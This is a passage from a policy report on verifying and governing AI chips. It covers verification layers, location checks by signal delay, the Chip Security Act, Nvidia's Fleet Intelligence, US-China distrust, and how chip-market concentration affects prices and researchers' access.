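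Shavit also estimated that if the world had 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would need to examine about 232,000 a year to catch a run of that size. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 people, fewer than the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The stock he assumed for this future case equals 30 million H100s. Designers had sold about 21 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and were adding more than 4 million a quarter, so the present stock is already roughly that large.

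The directory and the sampling work for any chip with a permanent serial number. The logging firmware is specific to a chip design, because it has to interrupt the chip, read its memory and find the weights. Where the weights are also depends on the developer's software. For a chip without attestation, Shavit suggests permanently attaching the chip to a CPU that supports attestation and letting the CPU manage the logging. The trusted cluster also depends on the chip architecture, because an auditor can't yet reliably repeat training on a different chip. Shavit expected that keeping compatible clusters available could be "quite challenging".

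If 5,000 of the developer's 100,000 chips are a different design that is just as fast but has no logging firmware, the whole 3,800-chip job can run on them. The inspector could then examine all the other 95,000 chips and find no record of the job.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues address this kind of gap with redundancy. They describe six largely separate layers of verification, each of which could check compliance without the others if fully built. The table shows how much each layer depends on the chip.

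| Layer | Source of evidence | What inspectors must redo for a new chip design |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Signed records of the chip's own work | Almost everything, including a review of its secure boot and secret key |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between servers or chips | Connections and models of normal traffic |
| Analog sensors | Power use and other readings, plus repeated samples of work | Estimates of normal power and speed, and machines for repeating the work |
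| Whistleblower programmes | Staff who report violations | Nothing |
| Interviews | Staff who answer inspectors' questions | Nothing |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Nothing |

The security features show most clearly what a chip did, but only some chips support them. If the dominant design has a flaw in its circuits, a firmware update may not fix it, so a government that relies on one company's security features risks having to replace much of the chip stock at once. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023 alone, and replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion.

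Taps, sensors and guarantee processors such as the flexHEG are separate devices that operators could add to some existing chips. The devices can be the same for every type of chip, but their readings are of little use until somebody has measured what compliant work looks like on each type. The strongest versions also need changes to the hardware next to the chip.

The layers that rely on people apply to any chip and need the least preparation, but nobody knows how well they work. A whistleblower programme is more likely to expose a project with 500 staff than one with 10 loyal ones, and a government may be able to frighten its own employees into silence. Baker and colleagues think these layers could provide some assurance early on, while the technical layers still need considerable research. For a government facing a mixed stock of chips today, the layers that rely on people are probably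 the most practical way to cover designs that have no technical check.

### What can a small unmonitored share do?

Shavit points out that chips outside the system set a lower limit on the training run it can detect. The time such chips need is

time = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, which is about the 16-bit speed of an H100. If the auditor can't account for 1% of them, those 100 chips can perform 10²⁴ operations in about 116 days. If the auditor can't account for 10%, those 1,000 chips can do it in about 12 days. For comparison, Shavit puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at about 3 × 10²³ operations.

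These times assume that every chip runs at full speed. At a more realistic 40% of that speed, the same work takes 289 days with 1% of the chips and 29 days with 10%. But the same percentage is more dangerous in a larger data centre. A US executive order, since repealed, required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. At full speed, 1,000 chips would take more than three years to perform that many operations, while 10% of a 100,000-chip data centre would take 116 days.

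About 35% of the AI computing capacity sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025, or roughly 7 million H100-equivalents, came from designers other than Nvidia. If a scheme covered every Nvidia chip perfectly and nothing else, someone who gathered 1% of the remaining chips in one place could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 16 days at full speed. Covering only the market leader's chips therefore isn't enough to detect a determined cheater, even if that company has most of the market.

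The location of unmonitored chips also matters. A thousand identical chips in one building are much more useful for training than a thousand scattered among many owners, because training needs fast connections between chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that scattering may offer less protection as developers get better at training across distant sites. They also describe how a few compromised chips could carry training results between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

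When a fleet mixes chip designs, an auditor can miss some of the work it does if they have no tool for one of the designs, or only a rough estimate of its speed. If that estimate is 10% too low for a group of 10,000 chips, the operator can hide about 1,000 chips' worth of work.

### How location verification works

Finding out where a chip is requires less knowledge of the chip than finding out what it computes. In the method O'Gara and colleagues describe, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a challenge over the internet. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

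maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and 300 in empty space. Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply 10 milliseconds after it queries a chip. The chip must be within 1,000 kilometres if the signal went by fibre, and within 1,500 kilometres by any route. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

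Real replies are slower than this minimum because cables take detours, networks get busy and the chip needs time to sign. At fibre speed, each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometres to the possible distance. A regulator can get a tighter estimate by assuming typical internet delays, but then an operator with a private cable or a satellite link can make a distant chip look closer. Assuming the speed of light in empty space prevents this but leaves a larger area where the chip could be. Using several landmarks in different places reduces that area. The method is least useful near a border, where a few dozen kilometres separate a legal site from an illegal one.

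In the more serious attack, a smuggler extracts the chip's secret key and loads it onto another device in Malaysia, which could then respond to the landmark while the real GPU worked in China. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. The landmark would then get no response, but the same happens when a chip is broken, switched off or kept off the internet for security, so a government has to decide how long a chip may go without responding before someone visits the site.

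Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites cost estimates from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and the landmarks would require 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. A second chip designer would have to write its own firmware but could use the same landmarks, because timing a chip's reply and checking its signature don't depend on how the chip does arithmetic. Adding more designs is therefore cheap, provided each chip can protect its key.

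Even a perfect location check doesn't identify who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent GPUs in Malaysia without moving them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on this kind of remote access on 16 November 2026.

### The Chip Security Act

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have sent many there through other countries. Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make smuggling harder. TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs* quotes the original text, which gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Chipmakers would also have to report signs of diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March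 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

In early December 2026 the proposal was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose consent the sponsors needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass that bill, which it has done every year for half a century. By then the proposal called for "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which is broader than location verification. According to Infobae, an Argentine news site, companies could comply through site inspections, sworn statements or signals from the chip.

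This flexibility makes the rule workable for a mixed market, because a designer whose chips can't sign a reply could rely on inspections until they can. But compliance may then provide very different amounts of evidence, since a smuggler can sign a false statement far more easily than extract a secret key.

The industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable. But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said privately that the company could comply, though they never put it in writing. Nvidia hasn't confirmed this.

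Transformer reports that researchers demonstrated the basic method of checking a chip's location on Nvidia H100s, using ordinary rented servers as landmarks, and Nvidia now offers its own location tool. There is less evidence that the method would work for millions of chips or against operators who try to cheat. O'Gara and colleagues list as open questions how accurate it would be around restricted countries and how often it would wrongly accuse honest owners. A demonstration on one company's chips also doesn't show that another company's chips keep their keys secure.

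### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA (2026) describes its tool, Fleet Intelligence, as a service for companies to monitor large numbers of GPUs. The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends data on temperature, power, faults and settings to an Nvidia cloud service. The tool also uses Nvidia's attestation software to check the firmware. The program's source code is public. TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster, reported before the launch that the tool would estimate a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers, starting with the Blackwell generation.

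Nvidia's software for monitoring where its AI GPUs are running was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, pointed out that this made it a poor defence against smuggling, because a smuggler would decline to use it. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that some AI-focused cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the software. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the software will support Commerce Department audits and that Nvidia will also visit sites after delivery.

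Nvidia's dominance makes its demand for monitoring effective. Official partners get preferred access to scarce chips, so they have a strong reason to accept monitoring. A designer with 4% of the market would probably lose customers if it made the same demand alone. But the policy then depends on Nvidia's willingness to enforce it against its customers. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company hasn't disclosed any penalties for failing to comply.

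Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. 100,000 H100s would be about 0.7% of the Nvidia capacity sold from 2022 to 2025, and the same number of B200s, which are about 2.5 times as fast, would be about 1.8%. A single campus planned in Indonesia could hold up to 170,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to Zawya's *NVIDIA unlocks AI compute at scale*. The comparison with the world's whole stock is imperfect, because the requirement targets places where smuggling is likely, and many of the other GPUs belong to large American companies. Still, the tool is far from being a general register of AI chips.

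Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's hardware, so AMD, Google and Amazon would need their own way to meet a rule that covers all exported chips. AMD is most like Nvidia because it sells GPUs that buyers can resell. The root of trust it plans for future GPUs could sign replies to a landmark. Until those GPUs are available, the server's CPU could sign instead, but this would be weaker evidence of the GPUs' location because a smuggler could remove them and leave the CPU in place.

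Google and Amazon run most of the chips they design in their own data centres. They already know where these chips are, and a government could check their records by visiting a fairly small number of sites. Checking becomes harder as Google starts selling TPUs to customers who install them in their own buildings, because a government would then have the same problems finding and checking those TPUs as it has with Nvidia GPUs.

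### Chinese chips and mutual distrust

Nvidia appeals to American regulators because it could give them control over chips abroad, but that control worries Chinese regulators. If Washington can ask one company to add a location check to chips in Chinese data centres, it might also ask for a way to spy on the data centres or switch off the chips. According to TRT World, China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors.

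Nvidia says its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), and argues that hackers would exploit any such feature. Jacobs adds that Fleet Intelligence can't disable a GPU and that customers can read the program's code. This offers some reassurance about the program, but the regulator still can't read the chip's firmware or compare its circuits with a published design, so it has to trust Nvidia's statement about the chip itself.

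Future laws could make the suspicion more reasonable. According to Infobae, Foster plans to propose in 2027 that advanced chips should need a licence to operate. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, a licence would permit a certain amount of computing, a meter on the chip would count it, and the chip would slow down or stop when the licence ran out. Intel already sells licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors. Licensing would deter smuggling more than a location check does, because a smuggled chip would lose its value. It would also let whoever issues the licences shut down another country's data centres.

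Chinese buyers can turn to domestic suppliers instead. Huawei's share of the capacity sold worldwide grew only slightly in the first half of 2026 and was still about 3%. Transformer reported in 2025 that China aimed to triple its production of AI chips in 2026, and that mandatory tracking could make Huawei more attractive to foreign buyers as well. Tracking is only one reason to switch, and probably a smaller one than the export restrictions. Buyers who move to Huawei are out of reach of Nvidia's firmware and the Chip Security Act.

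An American tracking rule can therefore slow the flow of American chips to China, but it can't show what China is doing with its own. A treaty would have to cover both, and neither government would accept evidence that only the other side's vendor can vouch for. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to avoid this:

- Both sides could use the same simple monitoring devices, with public designs that experts from each side have examined.
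- The right to approve a chip's firmware could pass from the vendor to the inspectors.
- In a trusted cluster, the inspecting side could supply and guard the computers, while the inspected side controlled every connection out of the building.
- With licences, the country under inspection could issue its own, while the other side watched the requests without being able to refuse them.

The mix of chips causes the most trouble in the trusted cluster. To repeat Chinese training on the same architecture, the American side would need Huawei chips, which it might suspect of giving false results. If it used Nvidia chips, it would have to accept larger numerical differences, and China might suspect those chips of leaking its models. Physical control of the building would limit leaks, but the two sides might have to cross-check short samples on both kinds of chip to catch false results.

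Counting chips would require a similar exchange. Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's, and a way to find undeclared factories. Shavit suggests tracking the lithography machines that print circuits on silicon, because few companies make them. Such access has precedents. Under the START nuclear treaties, Russia allowed random American inspections of its missiles in return for assurance that the United States was keeping to the same limits.

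### Should governments start with Nvidia or wait for a common design?

O'Gara and colleagues warn against mechanisms that fit only one kind of cluster. Their example is a rule that limits how many chips an operator may connect. A regulator could base the rule on Nvidia's management software, which can already show how Nvidia's chips are linked. But data centres use different network layouts and equipment from other suppliers with their own tools, and O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could adapt the software to every combination. Such a rule could also give Nvidia an advantage, because operators who bought other chips would have to find a different way to comply.

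The case for adding monitoring features now is that chips stay in use for years. Shavit argues that the sooner designers add these features, the more chips will have them, and the more time engineers will have to find mistakes. To illustrate the effect of a delay, suppose that sales double every year, nobody retires old chips, and Nvidia keeps the 62.5% share of new capacity that it had in the second quarter of 2026. The table shows how much of the world's stock would have monitoring features under three policies.

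| Years from now | Nvidia's new chips, starting now | All new chips, starting in two years | Nvidia now, the others in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 0% | 31% |
| 2 | 47% | 0% | 47% |
| 3 | 55% | 50% | 73% |
| 4 | 59% | 75% | 87% |

The rule for Nvidia alone does better for the first three years, then falls behind because it can never cover more than Nvidia's share. Starting with Nvidia and adding the other suppliers later does best. But the model overstates how well both of these policies would work, because it assumes that nobody changes supplier to avoid monitoring. The operators most likely to switch are the ones a government most wants to watch, and the calculation of unaccounted chips shows how few chips they would need.

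How much of the chip stock a rule must cover also depends on its purpose. Incomplete coverage still helps slow smuggling, because most smuggled chips have been Nvidia's and each one that inspectors trace leaves one fewer in the wrong hands. But covering 59% of the stock might provide little assurance for a treaty that limits training, because an entire forbidden run can take place on chips of a single uncovered design.

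A government that starts with Nvidia can make it easier to add other designers later by specifying the evidence a chip must provide rather than the product that provides it. To verify location, for example, a rule could require the chip to reply within a stated time and sign the reply with a key that an independent laboratory has tried and failed to extract. Nvidia could meet such a standard first, and AMD or Google could meet it later with different circuits. Nobody can yet write an equally simple standard for monitoring what a chip computes, because the evidence depends on the chip's architecture. Waiting for a common design makes more sense in that case, and governments could use inspections and whistleblower programmes in the meantime.

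## What do concentration and diversity cost in money and access?

Because Nvidia dominates the market, outsiders can buy its chips and reuse existing software, but Nvidia charges about four times what its products cost to make. Rival chips lower costs mainly for companies large enough to bargain or to employ specialist programmers. Rival chips also do little to spread ownership, because the largest cloud companies own most of the capacity whichever chips they choose.

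### Which chips do researchers use?

Universities, small firms and auditors gain the most from off-the-shelf accelerators. A university can buy an Nvidia GPU, or rent one by the hour, and run code that another laboratory wrote for Nvidia GPUs. An auditor can get the same type of GPU that a developer uses without help from the developer or its cloud company.

The usual evidence for Nvidia's popularity among researchers is Air Street Press' *91% of AI papers used NVIDIA in 2024*, whose headline is too broad. The research company Zeta Alpha counted papers that reported using particular chips and found 44,389 for Nvidia, 1,702 for Google's TPUs, 604 for Apple and 264 for AMD. The 91% is Nvidia's share of all such counts, so it leaves out papers that name no chip, and a paper that uses two vendors' chips probably counts twice. The figures in the article give Nvidia about 93%, perhaps because the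 total behind the 91% includes categories the article doesn't list.

Nvidia's share has hardly changed since. Based on papers published by 1 June, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects that Nvidia will have 44,715 of 49,339 counts for the full year, again about 91%. AMD's count nearly doubled but is still only 472. Groq has the highest count among start-ups, at 264. Papers that use start-ups' chips often have an author from the chip company, so few independent researchers have experience with these chips.

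Most of these researchers don't have Nvidia's newest chips. The A100, from 2020, accounts for 34% of Nvidia's projected count in 2026, the H100 and H200 for 22%, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, for 15%. Blackwell accounts for 2%, although it made up half of the world's AI computing capacity by mid-2026. A researcher with an A100 can test whether a service runs a cheaper copy of a model, but can't expect the A100's results to match an H100's digit for digit.

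The leading laboratories are signing contracts for chips from companies other than Nvidia. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* (2026) lists deals with a disclosed size in gigawatts as of October 2026. Nvidia would supply 10 of OpenAI's roughly 29 gigawatts and 1.3 of Anthropic's 13.3. Most of these figures are upper limits, and only a letter of intent covers OpenAI's 10 gigawatts from Nvidia. But if the deals go ahead, researchers who know only Nvidia's chips will be less able to reproduce what these two companies do.

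### What have governments funded since 2020?

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* argued in 2020 that outsiders need their own computing power to check industry's claims. The main American response is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. NSF listed research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI among the pilot's first priorities. NAIRR has supported more than 800 projects, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. In 2026, a group of senators reintroduced a bill to make NAIRR permanent.

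Private companies supply part of the computing, and they can withdraw it. Texas Tech University's *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025) listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause" in September 2025. Researchers could still apply for Microsoft's cloud and for chips from Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova. The partners also include OpenAI and Anthropic, so a researcher who wants to check a leading developer may depend on that developer's willingness to provide access.

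Newer grants pay mostly for staff and coordination. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre for NAIRR. According to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, the award is worth up to $35 million over as many as five years and can't pay for research or new hardware. NSF is also offering $100 million for up to ten regional AI hubs because, it says, access to AI infrastructure "remains highly uneven". CC Daily's *NSF launches $100M AI hub program* (2026) reports that NSF's money goes to coordination and training, and that the hubs' partners must find the computing themselves.

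Public money supports some machines that outsiders can use. Georgia Tech's Nexus supercomputer received $20 million from NSF and will reserve at least 90% of its capacity for researchers across the country, according to CBS News' *Georgia Tech's new AI supercomputer could help advance medicine*. Researchers apply through peer review, so someone checking a company's claim competes with people designing drugs and robots. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AI Testbed* offers time on less common designs from Cerebras, Groq, Graphcore and SambaNova.

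These sums are small compared with what the industry spends. If NSF spent the whole $100 million on Nvidia B200s at $37,000 each, it could buy about 2,700, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. xAI's Colossus 1 data centre has 200,000 Nvidia GPUs of the previous generation. Germany's public JUPITER supercomputer has 23,536 Nvidia GPUs.

An auditor can use a smaller machine to check answers or short stretches of training. Suppose an H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, runs at 40% of that, and rents for $2 an hour (an invented price). Repeating a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million, more than the hubs programme. Repeating a thousandth of it would cost about $139,000, which an ordinary research grant could cover. The auditor would still need the developer's data and saved copies of the model.

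### Nvidia's margins and the queue for chips

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after production costs, so

price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At that margin, a product that costs $10,000 to make sells for about $39,700, compared with $20,000 at a margin of 50%. Spending on research doesn't explain much of the difference, because Nvidia's total operating expenses, including research, came to about 8% of its revenue. The margin covers everything Nvidia sells, but data-centre products bring in 93% of the revenue. Nvidia expects a margin of 71–72% in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Higher production costs could cause such a fall as easily as lower prices could.

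Shortages raise the price of renting GPUs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% between January and May 2026, most likely because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. A researcher with a fixed grant can rent about 23% fewer hours after a 30% rise.

Cloud giants such as Microsoft and Amazon, known as hyperscalers, get most of Nvidia's chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that they accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. Revenue doesn't measure waiting times, but a company that orders billions of dollars' worth of chips years ahead can probably secure an earlier place in the queue than a university can.

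Nvidia also reserves supplies for itself. Its commitments to suppliers grew from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly through long-term contracts for memory. This should help Nvidia's customers get their chips, but it may leave less memory for smaller chip designers.

A buyer who turns to in-house chips, such as Google's TPUs, may also have to wait. SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 20% of the TPUs shipped between July 2026 and the end of 2027 will be sold directly to Anthropic, in addition to the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic rents. Meta is another very large customer, according to The Decoder's *Meta signs multi-billion dollar deal to rent Google's TPUs*. Much of the supply that Google provides to other companies is therefore going to those that already have enormous amounts of computing power.

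### Did TPUs save OpenAI 30%?

Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, published by SemiAnalysis, used their own cost model to estimate that the existence of TPUs had saved OpenAI about 30% across its Nvidia chips. This estimate is the source of the best-known claim that rival chips lower Nvidia's prices. They argued that Nvidia preferred investing in its largest customers to cutting prices, because price cuts would reduce its margin and alarm investors. The 30% is therefore an estimate of what Nvidia's support was worth to OpenAI, and they didn't report a lower price per chip. The Decoder's *The mere existence of Google TPUs reportedly saved OpenAI 30%* described it as a discount that OpenAI had negotiated.

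The estimate appeared two months after Nvidia had said it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI built 10 gigawatts of data centres, or $10 billion per gigawatt. If each gigawatt needed $35 billion of Nvidia equipment (an assumed figure), the investment would equal about 29% of that bill. This may be roughly how the 30% arose. But an investor receives shares in return, so the real saving is

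saving = (investment − value of the shares) ÷ price of the chips

If the shares are worth what Nvidia pays for them, OpenAI saves nothing on its chips, but it gets cash it might have struggled to raise elsewhere.

The investment also never happened in that form. The companies still hadn't signed the deal in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025), and two months later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the $100 billion pledge was "never a commitment" (Wu and Lichtenberg, 2026). The companies then replaced the plan with a $30 billion investment (eWeek, 2026), so the 30% figure is now poor evidence of what OpenAI pays.

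Nvidia's accounts show no general price cut either. Its gross margin rose from 73.4% to 74.8% in the year to October 2026, while Google was gaining market share. If competition is helping large customers, it is probably through investments and guarantees. Hong (2026) reports in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* that Nvidia agreed in August 2026 to guarantee up to $105 billion for OpenAI's planned data centre in Ohio. If such a guarantee lowered the interest rate on that sum by one percentage point (another invented figure), it would save about $1 billion a year. Nvidia will also be the only chip supplier for the first phase of the campus, so competition for a customer can end with that customer using fewer kinds of chip. Patel and colleagues see a similar effect among smaller cloud companies. Those in which Nvidia has invested, such as CoreWeave and Lambda,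 have a strong incentive to avoid rivals' chips.

There is better evidence that TPUs are cheaper for companies that actually use them. In tests published in September 2026, SemiAnalysis found that Google's Ironwood TPU gave up to 50% more performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. At best, a customer could do the same work for a third less. An ordinary customer may save less, since Patel and colleagues expect the largest TPU customers to get especially low prices.

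### What does it cost to use several designs?

A cheaper chip saves money only if the customer's software runs well on it. Patel and colleagues estimated that Anthropic could use 19% of a rented TPU's peak speed and still pay no more for training than with an Nvidia GB300 system running at 30% of its peak. They expected Anthropic to reach 40%, because it employs former Google engineers who know the TPU's compiler and can write custom code for the chip. Less skilled customers would probably do worse, since Google hasn't released some of the tools that its own staff use.

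From the break-even point of 19%, one can work out the saving at other speeds:

saving = 1 − 19% ÷ share of peak speed achieved on the TPU

Suppose a company needs five specialists at $500,000 a year each (invented figures) to move its code to TPUs and keep it running well. The last column shows how much the company would have to be spending on Nvidia chips each year for the saving to cover the cost of these specialists.

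| Share of TPU's peak speed | Cost compared with the GB300 | Yearly spending needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 52% lower | $4.8 million |
| 25% | 24% lower | $10.4 million |
| 19% | The same | Never breaks even |
| 15% | 27% higher | Never breaks even |

A laboratory that spends billions on computing would recover the cost within days if it saved 40%. A university department that spends $200,000 a year could save about $105,000 at most, far less than one specialist's salary. Better PyTorch support from Google and Amazon should reduce the number of specialists needed, but some of the work will recur whenever the model or the chip changes.

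Auditors need a reference machine for each chip architecture, so another design is mostly an expense for them, while the savings go to the developer. A regulator could require developers who use an uncommon chip to pay for the reference machine, or at least to lend auditors one. Lending would cost the developer less, but the auditor would then have to trust equipment supplied by the company it is checking.

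### Do more designs mean more owners?

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud companies' share of AI computing capacity rose to 71% by the end of 2025, even as Google's chips were gaining on Nvidia's. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's capacity. When Google makes more TPUs for its own data centres, the range of chips in use grows while ownership becomes more concentrated.

Off-the-shelf chips can spread ownership more widely, even if they all come from one company. Nvidia's data-centre sales to customers other than hyperscalers grew by 195% in the year to October 2026, against 71% for hyperscalers, and made up 44% of its data-centre sales. Those customers include businesses and smaller cloud companies that could not afford to design a chip. Wider ownership doesn't guarantee a wider range of users, though, because smaller cloud companies can also supply large AI developers,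 as CoreWeave does for Anthropic.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025. Its deliberately simple projection starts them at 20% and assumes their computing power grows a third faster each year than the world's, which would bring their share to about 80% within five years. Academics and auditors would then have to share the rest with every other customer, regardless of who designs the chips.

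### Four arrangements compared

The table rates four ways of supplying AI chips. Ratings marked † rest mainly on judgement, because nobody has tried the arrangement on a large scale or the evidence is indirect. The ratings for in-house chips are for the case where outsiders can only rent them, as was true of TPUs until recently.

| | One dominant off-the-shelf vendor | Several off-the-shelf vendors | In-house chips, rental only | Separate national supply chains |
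|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Poor: the vendor charges about four times its costs | Good†: buyers can switch if they can move their software | Fair: cheaper for skilled users, with little gain for others | Poor†: each country pays for its own designs and factories |
| Outside access | Good: anyone can buy or rent the chip and reuse public code | Fair†: chips are on sale, but outsiders need software for each | Fair: customers can rent, but the owner decides who gets capacity | Poor†: foreign auditors may get neither chips nor software |
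| Attestation | Fair: it works today, but one company certifies every chip | Fair†: no single company certifies every chip, but support varies | Poor†: one company may design, certify and operate the chip | Poor†: neither side trusts the other's keys |
| Recomputation | Good: one reference machine per architecture allows close checks | Fair: auditors need more machines or wider tolerances | Fair†: auditors may have to rent from the company they are checking | Poor†: results differ more, and each side may distrust the other's machines |
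| Inspection | Fair: samples are easy to buy, but the layout is secret | Fair†: the same problem, with a separate review for each design | Poor: outsiders can't buy a chip to take apart | Poor†: inspectors need access to a rival's designs and factories |
| Shared failure | Poor: one flaw can affect most chips | Fair: designs differ, but factories and some software are shared | Fair†: a flaw may spare other companies' chips but affect the owner's whole fleet | Good†: separate factories and designs leave fewer faults in common |
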